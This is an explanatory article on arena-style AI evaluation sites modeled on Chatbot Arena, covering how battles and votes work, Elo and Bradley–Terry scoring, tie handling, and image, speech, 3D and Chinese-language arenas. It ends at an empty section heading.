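# Arena-style evaluation platforms modeled on Chatbot Arena

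## How Chatbot Arena works and how its format spread

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI chatbots by the votes of its visitors. A visitor types a question, reads two answers from models whose names the site hides, and picks the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into a ranking. LMSYS, a research group, opened the site in late April 2023. The group began as a collaboration between UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). LMSYS's launch post of 3 May, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), contained the first ranking, which covered nine models and about 4,700 votes. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper by Chiang, Zheng and colleagues that sets out the method, reports some 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users by January 2024.

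Most tests of language models at the time were fixed lists of questions with known answers. Such tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but Chiang and colleagues saw two faults in them. The questions can leak into the data used to train later models, and much of what people ask a chatbot has no single right answer. The second fault matters at least as much for images, synthetic voices and 3D models, and people who work on those soon borrowed Chatbot Arena's method. Sites that use this method are now called "arenas". They rank AI models by asking people to choose between two or more outputs without knowing which models made them.

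### One battle, step by step

A battle is one comparison of two models' outputs for the same prompt, the text that a user gives a model. Users start with an empty box because LMSYS deliberately offered no ready-made prompts, partly to keep people interested and partly to collect a wide range of real questions. Developers also cannot train a model in advance on questions that nobody has asked yet. The prompts ranged from role-play to programming advice and came in more than 100 languages, though 77% of the conversations were in English.

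The site then picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". If visitors chose the models themselves, they would presumably pick ones they already knew, and new models would get few votes. The selection is random, but some pairs are more likely to appear than others. In the first week, LMSYS paired models that it expected to be close in strength, then switched to equal chances. Later it again favored closely matched pairs, where the outcome is least certain, and weighted each vote in the final calculation to correct for the uneven selection.

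Hiding the models' names keeps voters from judging a model by its reputation, but a visitor can still ask a model who made it. LMSYS therefore discarded conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Since July 2025 the site has also used an AI classifier to detect prompts that try to reveal a model's identity. Such prompts affect less than 4% of votes, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

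To vote, the user presses one of four buttons, which stand for a win for Model A, a win for Model B, a tie, and two bad answers. Anyone who cannot decide after one answer can keep chatting with both models before voting, and the last two buttons let undecided voters avoid guessing. Chiang and colleagues asked for a preference rather than a mark out of ten because they reasoned that thousands of strangers would never apply the same grading scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.

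Later evidence supports that choice. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1%, and for the same pair it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. People became harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. A site that collected scores out of ten would probably have recorded a decline in models that had not changed.

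The models' names appear only after the vote. The visitor can then keep talking to the two models, but LMSYS ignores any vote from someone who has already seen the names.

### From votes to scores

LMSYS first scored the models with the Elo system, which chess organizations use to rate players. Each model has a number, and the gap between two numbers predicts how often one model will beat the other. In the form given by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, with R(A) and R(B) for the two scores, the formula is:

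P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

Equal scores give each side a 50% chance. Inverting the formula converts results into a lead in points, equal to 400 · log10(wins / losses). A model that wins 64 of 100 battles against another leads it by 400 · log10(64/36), or about 100 points. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 500 points to every model's score would not change the predicted win rates.

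After only a hundred battles, however, sampling error means the true lead in this example could plausibly be anywhere between roughly 30 and 175 points. Arenas therefore collect many votes (Chatbot Arena had about 8,000 per model by early 2024) and show a confidence interval beside each score, the range within which the model's true score plausibly lies.

In chess, Elo scores change after every game by the formula new score = old score + K × (actual result − expected result), where a win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and K sets the size of the step. Recent games weigh more than old ones, which suits human players, who improve and decline. This is a defect for an AI model that stays the same, because the final scores depend on the order of the battles. If models A and B both start at 1000, with K at 32, and A wins the first battle and B the second, A finishes on about 998.5 and B on about 1001.5.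 If B wins first and A second, A finishes ahead, even though each model still has one win. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reproduces a demonstration in which running Chatbot Arena's own battles in reverse order shifted the scores substantially.

LMSYS at first worked around the problem by shuffling the battles 1,000 times and combining the results. That steadied the scores but produced confidence intervals that were too wide. In December 2023 it changed methods, as an update post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), explains. The replacement was the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one strength number, here called s:

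P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A)))

This is the same curve as Elo's in different units, and multiplying the strengths by about 174 converts them to Elo points. Elo updates its ratings one battle at a time, while this method finds the set of strengths that makes the whole record of wins and losses most probable, so the order of the battles doesn't matter. Because all the strengths are calculated together, a win over a strong opponent counts for more than a win over a weak one, and two models that have never been paired can still be compared through opponents they share.

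The method assumes that a model never changes. This is true of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are public and fixed, but it may not be true of a model that a company runs on its own servers and can change without notice. LMSYS therefore stopped pooling the votes for different versions of GPT-4, and rated the March 2023 version at 1201 points and its June successor at 1152. It could not tell whether users really preferred the older version or whether the voters and the competing models had changed in between.

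Ranks depend on the scores' confidence intervals as well as the scores themselves. In the scheme Chiang and colleagues describe, a model drops a place only when another model's entire interval lies above its own, so several models can share first place.

The formula covers only wins and losses, so ties need a separate rule. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. If A wins 50 battles, loses 22 and ties 28, splitting the ties gives A a score of 64 out of 100, the same 100-point lead as before. Discarding the ties leaves 50 wins and 22 losses, a lead of about 143 points. Splitting ties therefore narrows the rating gaps between models, and it assumes that a tie is evidence of equal ability.

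Tang and colleagues doubt that idea. Ties made up 30–40% of the battles in the three Chatbot Arena datasets they examined. When they had scoring systems that update after each battle, including an online version of Bradley–Terry, skip the ties, the scores predicted later battles slightly better, ties included. The average relative gains ranged from 0.5% to 3% depending on the system. Ties were also about a third more likely on prompts that an AI model had labeled as very easy or highly objective, while the closeness of two models' scores was almost unrelated to how often they tied. If two models both correctly answer "What is the capital of France?", the tie reveals little about either one. The gain for Bradley–Terry was only 1.1%, however, so the finding is a reason to interpret narrow gaps with care, but not to distrust the whole table.

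### Speech, 3D objects and science

LMSYS published code and data that imitators could use. Its launch post linked to the code for FastChat, the software that served the models; a notebook that calculated the scores; and a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models, datasets and small web applications called Spaces. Voters had to agree to the public release of their data, and a log that LMSYS released in August 2024 held almost 1.8 million battles.

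Hugging Face was involved in several of the arenas that followed. The developer realmrfakename worked with the company to build TTS Arena, for text-to-speech models, which opened in 2024 and was announced as "inspired by LMSys's Chatbot Arena". A visitor types a line of text, hears two anonymous voices read it, and picks one. TTS Arena's *Introduction* explains that older measures were inadequate because error rates show whether speech is intelligible but not whether it sounds lifelike, and opinion scores come from small laboratory panels. In the final table of the first version, published in *TTS Arena (Legacy)* (mrfakename, Srivastav and colleagues, 2024), the commercial model from ElevenLabs led with 1325 points and a 71.8% win rate. It had 23,847 votes, while some lower-ranked models had fewer than 900, so their scores are much less certain.

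TTS Arena's code is open, under a license that permits reuse. Another user runs a second speech arena on Hugging Face, *TTS-Spaces-Arena*, which is labeled as a duplicate of the original. Mrfakename and Srivastav's *TTS Arena 2.0* says that the second version of TTS Arena at first let people vote without logging in. But voters now need a Hugging Face account at least 30 days old.

SuperCLUE started a Chinese-language arena in 2023. In 2024, the university projects WildVision Arena and GenAI-Arena launched, LMSYS added an image-chat arena, and the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis opened an image arena.

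3D Arena opened in June 2024 for models that turn a picture into a 3D object. By 30 May 2025 it had collected 123,243 votes from 8,096 users on 19 models, according to *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025). Ebert works at Hugging Face, and the site runs on the company's tools. Voters log in with their Hugging Face accounts, and developers submit models by proposing changes to a Hugging Face dataset. Voters can rotate the objects and zoom in, but they do not supply the prompts. Every model works from the same 100 images, which makes comparison fairer but loses the protection of fresh prompts. The site kept plain Elo scores on the grounds that its rankings had stayed consistent over time.

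Presentation can have a large effect on such votes. The model TRELLIS appeared both as an ordinary mesh of polygons and as a "splat", a cloud of soft colored blobs that looks brighter on screen. The splat version scored 78 points higher, equivalent to beating the mesh version about 61% of the time, although professionals generally need meshes.

In 2025, the format spread to generated music with *Music Arena* and to scientific research with SciArena. *Music Arena* also collects data on how people listen. Answers on SciArena must be grounded in the research literature, and researchers vote on them because laypeople can hardly judge their quality.

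*LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 105 people with experience of writing AI papers and gave them pairs of literature reviews on topics within their own fields. The topics came from well-cited published surveys, not from the voters. For each pair, the experts chose between A, B, tie and both bad on five criteria: coverage of the literature, support for claims, structure, suggestions for research, and overall usefulness. The study collected about 3,000 such judgments, far fewer than Chatbot Arena, but each includes written reasons and provides much more information than one click.

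The experts also saw drafts by humans, without being told which ones they were. On overall usefulness, AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive battles against the human drafts, or 23%, which corresponds to a deficit of about 210 Elo points. Including human work lets an arena show how far the best model falls short of it, as well as how the models rank against each other.

### From Chatbot Arena to Arena

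Chatbot Arena itself also expanded. In September 2024 it moved from LMSYS's site to its own, lmarena.ai, and it took the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) says the move was meant to give it "more independence". By July 2025 it had separate leaderboards for vision (questions about pictures), image generation and image editing. It added text-to-video and image-to-video leaderboards that August.

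Video battles at first departed from the original procedure. They ran on Discord, a chat service, where several people could vote on the same pair of clips and the models' names appeared after two votes. Arena counted only the votes cast before the names appeared, but many of those came from people who had not written the prompt. Video battles opened on the website in January 2026, and since March only the person who wrote the prompt has been able to vote.

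LMArena renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026, saying it had "outgrown the 'LM'", short for language model. By then it reported more than 5 million monthly users and 60 million conversations a month. It has kept adjusting what counts as a battle. In March 2026 it began turning a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it started counting those votes. The votes had their own biases. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models did better when a model from the same developer had written the earlier responses in the chat. Arena now estimates both effects within the Bradley–Terry fit and removes them from the scores. In June it added a leaderboard for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. That leaderboard relies on signs such as retries and file downloads rather than preference votes alone.

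## WildVision Arena and GenAI-Arena: university projects for images and video

In February 2024, two university projects applied Chatbot Arena's format to images and video. WildVision Arena ranks vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. GenAI-Arena ranks models that create images, edit them or make short videos. The projects shared two researchers, Dongfu Jiang and Wenhu Chen, and scored battles in almost the same way. WildVision's team opened its first public thread, *Feedback are welcome!*, on 11 February, and GenAI-Arena counts its votes from the same day. A stable ranking takes many votes, and neither project had an audience as large as Chatbot Arena's.

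### Chatting about a picture

The non-profit Allen Institute for AI built WildVision Arena with the University of Washington, the University of Waterloo and UC Santa Barbara (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, *WILDVISION*, 2024). A visitor uploads an image, asks about it and reads answers from two anonymous models. Visitors can ask further questions before voting, though most did not (conversations averaged 1.34 rounds). The voting buttons are the same as on Chatbot Arena, but voters can also write down the reason for their choice. People mostly asked the models to recognize, describe or analyze something, and the images came most often from entertainment, such as games and films.

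The site collected 8,076 votes in 102 days, or about 79 a day. In 1,440 of those votes, the voter knew which models were answering. The leaderboard of 29 May 2024 listed 22 models, each with between 100 and 2,288 battles, far fewer than Chatbot Arena's average.

To check the quality of the votes, Lu and colleagues compared 100 of them with the judgments of two experts. Voters and experts agreed 72.5% of the time on average. Some of that agreement is luck, since two people clicking at random will sometimes press the same button. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

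kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

WildVision's kappa was 0.59, meaning that agreement between voters and experts was 59% of the way from chance (0) to perfect (1). Together with the raw agreement rate, this implies a chance agreement of about 33%. If voters could only pick one of the two models, chance agreement would be nearer 50%, so the check presumably included ties and "both bad" votes.

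The team also wanted a quicker way to rank a new model than waiting for votes, so it built WildVision-Bench from 500 varied prompts from the site's users, filtering out unsafe images and duplicates. An AI judge, GPT-4o, compares each model's answer with one from Claude 3 Sonnet and chooses among five verdicts, from much better to much worse. The resulting ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the arena's, where 1 would mean that the two rankings are in the same order.

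### LMSYS's image chats

LMSYS added images to Chatbot Arena in June 2024. *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) reports 17,429 votes in over 60 languages between 10 and 25 June, more than twice WildVision's total in about a sixth of the time. LMSYS could draw on Chatbot Arena's existing users. Anyone who uploaded a picture at the start of an ordinary battle received answers from two vision-language models, and everyone else got text models as before.

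*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset that the team released from the site later that year. It holds 200,000 ordinary chats and 30,000 battles, compared with about 10,000 battles in WildVision's public data. The questions also differed. About 61% of the battle prompts required a model to read text in the image, and many people uploaded homework or diagrams.

These differences seem to have affected the rankings. The open model LLaVA-NEXT 34B, also called LLaVA 1.6, scored 15 points above Claude 3 Sonnet on WildVision Arena but 63 points below it in the VisionArena battles. Sampling error alone probably doesn't explain a 78-point difference, and a model that describes film stills well may be worse at reading a worksheet.

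WildVision-Bench also agreed less closely with another arena's ranking. Chou and colleagues compared its ranking of 16 models with Chatbot Arena's image leaderboard and found a correlation of 0.80, versus 0.97 for VisionArena-Bench, their own set of 500 prompts. Each benchmark agrees best with the arena that supplied its prompts, so the 0.94 correlation shows that an AI judge can reproduce WildVision's ranking, but it is weaker evidence that the ranking holds for other users.

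Chou and colleagues also compared their users' votes with those of experts, in this case doctoral students. Leaving out ties, users and experts agreed on 72% of battles, and experts agreed with each other on 77%. With ties, the figures were 56% and 59%. Much of the disagreement between users and experts therefore reflects real differences of taste, so no voter could be expected to match the experts every time.

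Voters measurably favor long answers. Chou and colleagues added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation to account for the effect of style on each win. Length had by far the largest effect, especially when users only asked for a description of the picture. Most models can describe a picture, and voters called both answers bad in only 11% of these battles, compared with 31% for homework. When both answers are acceptable, style may well decide the vote. InternVL2, the highest-rated open model, wrote unusually long answers and did worse once the calculation accounted for style.

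### GenAI-Arena's stored pictures and fixed settings

TIGER-Lab, a research group at the University of Waterloo, runs GenAI-Arena, which ranks models separately for text-to-image generation, image editing and text-to-video generation. *GenAI Arena* (Jiang, Ku and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had ranked 35 open models on just over 9,000 votes by 24 October 2024. The 16 text-to-image models received 6,300 votes, the ten video models 2,024 and the nine editing models 1,154. Each vote compares two models, so the editing models averaged about 256 battles each.

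Unlike chatbots, which begin to answer almost at once, these models took between 5 and 120 seconds to produce one result. Few visitors would sit through many two-minute waits, so TIGER-Lab generated a large stock of outputs in advance, called GenAI-Museum. A visitor who pressed "Random Sample" immediately saw a stored prompt with the results of two random models. The first prompts came from two existing test sets, ImagenHub and VBench, and the team periodically added prompts from real users. Visitors could also type their own prompts and wait for the results.

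Reusing stored images saves computing time and helps the team spread votes evenly over prompts and models. It also removes the protection of fresh prompts, and because many voters judge the same image, a model that was unlucky with one image keeps losing votes because of it.

TIGER-Lab also looked for the best settings for each model and then fixed them, along with the prompt format, to keep a model from winning because someone had tuned it for a particular request. One such setting is the number of steps. Many image generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, and the number of steps affects both quality and speed. On GenAI-Arena, SDXL always took 50 steps, while SDXL-Turbo, a version built for speed, took one. WildVision, by contrast, let visitors adjust settings such as the randomness of the answers.

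Jiang and colleagues reviewed 350 votes themselves. They excluded 47 because of sexual or other unsafe content or technical faults. They judged 76% of the remaining 303 clearly reasonable and 7% wrong, and considered either choice defensible for the other 17%. This test is more lenient than WildVision's because the reviewers judged whether a vote made sense and did not have to make the same choice independently.

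The choice of prompts is a bigger concern. When the team prepared its image votes for publication, a safety filter cut them from about 4,300 to 1,700, and 86% of the removals were for sexual content. Roughly half of the anonymous image votes therefore involved prompts that the filter considered sexual. The leaderboard used 6,300 votes, far more than survived the filter, so it probably reflects those prompts too. The top-ranked model may not be the best one for other uses, such as product photographs.

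### AI judges of pictures and video

TIGER-Lab published the filtered votes as GenAI-Bench, a test of whether AI judges can predict human choices. Each judge sees two outputs and picks one of the four voting options. In 2024 the best judge, GPT-4o, matched the human vote 49% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Several open models did worse than chance, partly because they could not follow the instructions for answering.

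Later judges score much higher, although on an easier question. *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) scored judges on GenAI-Bench by pairwise accuracy, which measures how often a judge picks the output people preferred. Random guessing would get about half right. Gemini 3 Pro reached 73% on images and 81% on edits. WildVision's data suggest how much the easier question can raise scores. GPT-4V matched 57% of votes there when it had all four options, and 78% when Lu and colleagues counted only battles with a winner.

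Models have still improved, because older ones also score lower on the pairwise version. GPT-4.1 scored 61% on images and 69% on edits. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) reports that on a newer benchmark, MM-RewardBench2, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people 75% of the time on images and 77% on edits. Giving it explicit written criteria raised both figures to about 79%. The experts in the VisionArena check agreed with each other 77% of the time on a different task, so the best models may agree with people on still images about as often as people agree with each other.

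Video is harder for automated judges. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) paired generated clips with worse versions, usually made by changing one thing, such as the order of the scenes. People picked the better clip 96% of the time, while the best specialized judge did so 73% of the time. When the researchers cut a clip into six pieces and shuffled them, everyone in the human test noticed, but that judge was right only 61% of the time. The study did not include the newest general-purpose models, but a video ranking that relied on judges like those tested could still miss faults that viewers would spot.

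### Two leads of 103 points

Elo ratings predict how often one model will beat another, so they can be checked against the results of direct battles. On WildVision Arena, GPT-4o had 1235 points and its predecessor, GPT-4V, had 1132. On GenAI-Arena, the image model Playground v2.5 had 1122 and PixArt-σ had 1019. Both leads are 103 points, for which the Elo formula predicts a 64% win rate. In direct battles, GPT-4o beat GPT-4V 77% of the time, while Playground v2.5 beat PixArt-σ only 58% of the time.

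Small samples could account for much of this. Playground v2.5 had about 50 battles against most of its opponents. If its true win rate against PixArt-σ were 64%, its observed rate over 50 battles would fall between about 51% and 78% in 19 cases out of 20. A result of 77% is just compatible with that true rate over 50 battles, but it would be surprising over 100. GPT-4o was new and had only 434 battles in all, or about 20 per opponent if the site had spread them evenly.

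Ties probably explain part of GPT-4o's result as well. Both projects count a tie as half a win for each model, as LMSYS does, which brings ratings closer together. If the 77% covers only decisive battles, and this pair tied as often as WildVision's models did overall (29% of votes, including "both bad"), counting ties this way lowers GPT-4o's share to about 69%. Its lead would fall from 210 points to 141, much closer to the published 103. Ties cannot explain the result for the other pair, where the published lead is larger than the direct battles suggest.

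Jiang and colleagues suspect that uneven pairing skewed the ratings. Although GenAI-Arena chose its pairs at random, Playground v2.5 met SDXL-Turbo 93 times, nearly twice as often as it met most other models. They argue that a model can gain points from many "easy games" against weak opponents. This is only partly right, because the Bradley–Terry model accounts for the opponent's strength, so a long run of expected wins should not raise a score by itself. Uneven pairing can distort ratings when results do not fit on a single scale of strength. If Playground v2.5 beats SDXL-Turbo even more often than their overall strengths would suggest, extra battles between the two will raise its rating, which will then overstate its chances against PixArt-σ.

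First place in the image table is also uncertain. Playground v2.5 led with 1122 points, and FLUX.1-dev followed with 1114, but the published confidence interval for FLUX.1-dev ran from 1072 to 1159 and contained all of Playground v2.5's. Under Chatbot Arena's ranking rule, the two would share first place. The table included only open models, not commercial rivals such as Midjourney.

### Four pictures at a time

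*K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a project of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and UC Berkeley, shows voters four images or videos for one prompt to get more information from each vote. It shows several at once because people can take in several pictures at a glance, which they cannot do with long texts. Voters can pick the best, which settles three pairs (the winner against each of the others), or rank all four, which settles six.

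K-Sort Arena also scores models differently. It keeps an estimate of each model's strength and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is, and updates both after every vote. The leaderboard shows the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so a model cannot reach the top on a few lucky wins. To choose the next four models, the site starts with the one that has had the fewest comparisons. It then picks opponents of similar strength, favoring pairs that have seldom been compared. This addresses the uneven pairing in GenAI-Arena.

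Li and colleagues tested their system in a simulation with 50 imaginary models whose true order they knew. It needed 716 votes to get the whole order right, while Elo with random pairs needed 11,692, or 16.3 times as many. Showing four outputs at once accounts for little of that reduction. When the researchers kept their own scoring and matching and changed only the number of outputs, showing four required about half as many votes as showing two, and showing six brought little further benefit.

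The comparison also overstates the new system's advantage in two ways. First, a full ranking of four outputs contains six pairs, so 716 votes amount to 4,296 pairwise results, and the reduction counted in pairs is about 2.7 times. Second, the baseline was the original Elo system, which Chatbot Arena had already abandoned. The simulated voters were also unusually reliable. In the runs that allowed for mistakes, they contradicted the true order 5% of the time, whereas in GenAI-Arena's review 7% of votes were wrong and another 17% could have gone either way.

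The method saves effort only if each vote doesn't take too much longer. *K-Sort Arena* (2025) reports a small study of this in its supplement. The ten trained participants needed more effort to choose among four pictures than between two, but the researchers considered the increase acceptable. The difference mattered less with long prompts, because people spent most of their time reading.

K-Sort Arena's first real leaderboards, from August 2024, were based on just over 1,000 votes for about 40 models. All the voters were professors and graduate students in the field, and the team trained them to give equal weight to how the result looked and how well it matched the prompt. In the supplement, the team counts these votes as more than 6,000 pairwise comparisons. These provide less information than 6,000 separate votes would, because a person who misjudges one picture can get three pairs wrong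 at once. Commercial image models such as Midjourney and DALL-E took the top places. For the video leaderboard, the team had no access to OpenAI's Sora and used only samples that OpenAI had published. Companies tend to publish their best clips, so Sora's position is weak evidence of the quality of its ordinary output.

A follow-up, *K-Sort Eval* (2026), replaces the human voters with an AI judge. It reports results consistent with K-Sort Arena's, typically after fewer than 90 runs of a new model.

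### Which of the arenas are still active

WildVision's arena was online in 2025, but its team had last changed the site in December 2024. GenAI-Arena was running in late 2025, but its ratings folder had not changed since 24 March 2025, according to the file history of TIGER-Lab's *GenAI-Arena*. Its table is best read as a record of the open models of 2024 and early 2025. K-Sort Arena's leaderboards were more current, at about two months old in late 2025, according to the history of ksort's *K-Sort-Arena*. LMSYS's image-chat ranking continues as Vision Arena, to which Arena was still adding new models in October 2026.

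## CompassArena and other Chinese arenas

Chatbot Arena's ranking mostly reflects the preferences of people who write in English. According to Chiang and colleagues, Chinese was the second most common language up to January 2024, with only 5% of the conversations, or about 12,000 votes. Each vote compares two models, and the site had tested about 50, so the average model had fewer than 500 battles in Chinese. A score from so few battles has a margin of error of about ±30 points, too wide to separate models with similar scores.

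Later data have the same weakness. Arena released 135,634 votes from April to July 2025, covering 53 models, according to *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026). Chinese was again among the four most common languages, but 53 models form 1,378 pairs, so each pair has fewer than 100 votes on average across all languages. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) therefore used only 23 of the models, and still found pairs in which the winner seemed to depend on the language of the prompt. The data include no information about the voters, so nobody can tell who wrote a Chinese prompt or where they live. Chinese teams have built their own arenas to reach voters in China and to test more Chinese models.

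### SuperCLUE's battle site

SuperCLUE is a Chinese test suite for language models. Its makers began collecting votes on an anonymous battle site on 15 May 2023, less than two weeks after LMSYS's launch post. They named the site the LangYa Leaderboard, after a Chinese TV series about heroes who fight for first place. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports 9,900 rated queries. The site offered Chinese models such as ChatGLM and MiniMax, but the team had too little access to three other well-known ones, including Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan.

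The team wanted to know whether cheaper tests could predict what users prefer. It wrote 300 open-ended questions, each with a follow-up, then turned the initial 300 into a multiple-choice exam. GPT-4 judged the answers to the open-ended questions by comparing each with ChatGPT's. The team measured user preference by each model's share of wins and ties on the battle site.

This measure is crude because it counts a tie in full for both models, so even weak models can score well above 50%, and because it does not adjust for opponents' strength. The five Chinese models averaged 79%. If they met only one another, almost 60% of their battles must have been ties.

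| Model | Multiple-choice exam | Follow-up questions (wins and ties against ChatGPT) | Battle site (wins and ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 60.7% | 47.3% | 86.7% |
| Claude-instant | 64.3% | 69.4% | 86.0% |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 57.7% | 30.7% | 85.6% |
| ChatGLM-130B | 57.2% | 30.1% | 82.8% |
| RWKV-world-7B | 19.7% | 6.6% | 80.2% |
| Ziya-13B | 56.7% | 14.1% | 72.5% |
| MOSS | 41.0% | 15.2% | 69.0% |

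Xu and colleagues found that exam results had a correlation of 0.80 with results from the battle site, while results on the follow-up questions had a correlation of 0.90. A roughly equal mix of the two reached 0.94. They concluded that an exam alone is a poor guide to what users prefer but is useful when combined with open questions. But these correlations cover only the five Chinese models, and the team chose the weights of the mix to fit the same five.

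The conclusion looks fragile once the other two models are added. RWKV reportedly won or tied 80% of its battles, but that figure is probably a mistake, because it scored between 24% and 65% in all ten categories of the team's own breakdown by query type. Using 80%, the exam's correlation across all seven models is only 0.40. Replacing it with 43%, the average of RWKV's ten category scores, raises the correlation to 0.96, compared with 0.74 for the follow-up questions, which makes the exam the better predictor.

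### CompassArena and OpenCompass

CompassArena belongs to OpenCompass, the model-testing team at Shanghai AI Laboratory. *FlagEval-Arena* (Zheng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a rival site, reports that CompassArena dates from 2024, used LMSYS's FastChat software, and focused on chatbots and vision-language models and on technical users. Since Chatbot Arena used the same software, the first version of CompassArena presumably worked in much the same way.

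Some months after creating the arena's Hugging Face page, OpenCompass pointed it to a "new CompassArena", according to the file history of OpenCompass' *CompassArena*. Zheng and colleagues say that their design inspired a recent change to CompassArena's interface, which may be the same change. On the Hugging Face page, OpenCompass does not explain what else changed or give the launch date, partners, voting rules, number of votes or rating method.

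It is also unclear whether an AI judge now helps CompassArena's voters. OpenCompass could supply one, because it develops a judge model called CompassJudger. Hugging Face's *Open VLM Leaderboard* lists a CompassJudger leaderboard and CompassArena among the team's applications. The arena's page has the status "Running", but it only displays another website, so the status isn't evidence that anyone still updates the ranking. A rank on CompassArena means little without a vote count and a confidence interval.

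OpenCompass has documented its main work, automated testing, much more fully. *OpenCompass* (2026), the team's paper, describes software that runs models through more than 100 fixed test sets, splitting the work into small jobs that run in parallel. Simple rules grade answers that have a fixed form, such as multiple-choice letters. For creative writing and other open tasks, an AI judge compares the answer with one from a leading commercial model. A third method applies the rules first and sends only the rejected answers to the judge. The judge might recognize, for example, that "one half" and "0.5" are the same. This saves money, but it can only raise a model's score, because the judge never sees answers that the rules wrongly accepted.

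On open tasks, however, the grades reflect an AI judge's preferences. If OpenCompass published enough CompassArena votes, researchers could check whether Chinese users share those preferences.

### FlagEval-Arena's redesign

BAAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, opened FlagEval-Arena in late September 2024. Zheng and colleagues wrote new software instead of using FastChat to make the format easier to change. To attract voters from outside the technical community, they promoted the site on WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The site works on phones and offers newcomers a random selection of human-written prompts, whereas LMSYS deliberately left the prompt box empty. By the time of the 2025 paper, FlagEval-Arena had collected tens of thousands of valid votes.

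The team sorted about 2,000 text prompts by hand. Roughly 68% asked for information or explanations and 13% asked for writing. Only 8% concerned programming, and under 2% were math problems. Most current models can answer everyday requests like these well, which makes the models hard to tell apart.

Voters have six buttons instead of four. They can call either answer "better" or "much better", or choose a tie or "both bad". In the Bradley–Terry calculation, "much better" counts as a full win and "better" as three quarters of a win and a quarter of a loss. If every voter called model A "better" than model B, but not "much better", A would lead by about 190 points despite winning every battle. When the team ignored the strength of preferences, the ranking stayed almost the same.

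The two tie buttons received 15% of the votes, compared with 36% in a 2023 Chatbot Arena sample. Zheng and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the new buttons, which let people express a slight preference. That is plausible, but the users, prompts and models also differed, and nobody has tested the two sets of buttons on the same voters. Some of the additional decisive votes may be close to guesses. The second answer won 51.8% of the decisive votes. If the site assigns positions at random, chance alone would rarely push that share above 51% in 10,000 votes.

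FlagEval-Arena later added two experimental modes, partly because traffic had declined as people settled on a favorite chatbot. In the first, a visitor sends one prompt to several models and rates each answer from one to five. Rating five answers yields ten pairwise comparisons, much as K-Sort Arena gets more comparisons per vote by showing four pictures. FlagEval-Arena uses the ratings only to order the answers within one round, so it doesn't matter whether a voter is strict or generous. This addresses the reason Chiang and colleagues had rejected ratings, which was that people use scales differently. However, the site reveals each model's name as soon as the visitor rates its answer, so voters may judge the remaining answers against one whose maker they already know.

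The second mode is for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In ordinary battles, FlagEval-Arena's users strongly preferred models that replied quickly, so the votes were a poor measure of the quality of slower answers. The new mode includes at least one reasoning model in each battle and is meant for patient users with harder prompts. It hides the reasoning until after the vote.

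In the March 2025 text ranking, six of the top ten models were Chinese. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest score, 1149, but its confidence interval overlapped with those of three Chinese models (Doubao-pro, Nanbeige2-Turbo and GLM-4-Plus), and all four shared first place. Each model in the top ten received about 2,100 to 4,300 votes. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models, among the strongest in English, were not in the top ten.

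Claude's low position could have been found without a separate site, since Zheng and colleagues note that it agrees with Chatbot Arena's own leaderboard for Chinese prompts. Language therefore probably explains more of it than the new buttons or the recruitment on WeChat. FlagEval-Arena does add a wider choice of Chinese models and evidence about what a less technical public asks.

The site's voters also seem to care more about formatting than Chatbot Arena's do. Zheng and colleagues added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry calculation, as LMSYS had done. The resulting coefficients measure how strongly each feature is associated with winning. Bold text had a coefficient of 0.170, compared with nearly zero on Chatbot Arena, and headings had 0.156, compared with 0.043. After the adjustment, the scores moved closer together, o1-mini fell to third place, and GLM-4-Plus and Hunyuan-Turbo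 shared first. The team warns against concluding that bold text causes answers to win, because the well-formatted answers it examined were often more thorough.

FlagEval-Arena's ranking of vision-language models is less reliable than its ranking of text models. GPT-4o led the vision-language ranking with 241 votes and a reported margin of error of about 15 points, while text models with some 3,000 votes had a margin of 12. Since the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, 241 votes should give a margin of roughly 45 points, which is more than enough to change the order of the leading models.

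### Alibaba's AI Arena

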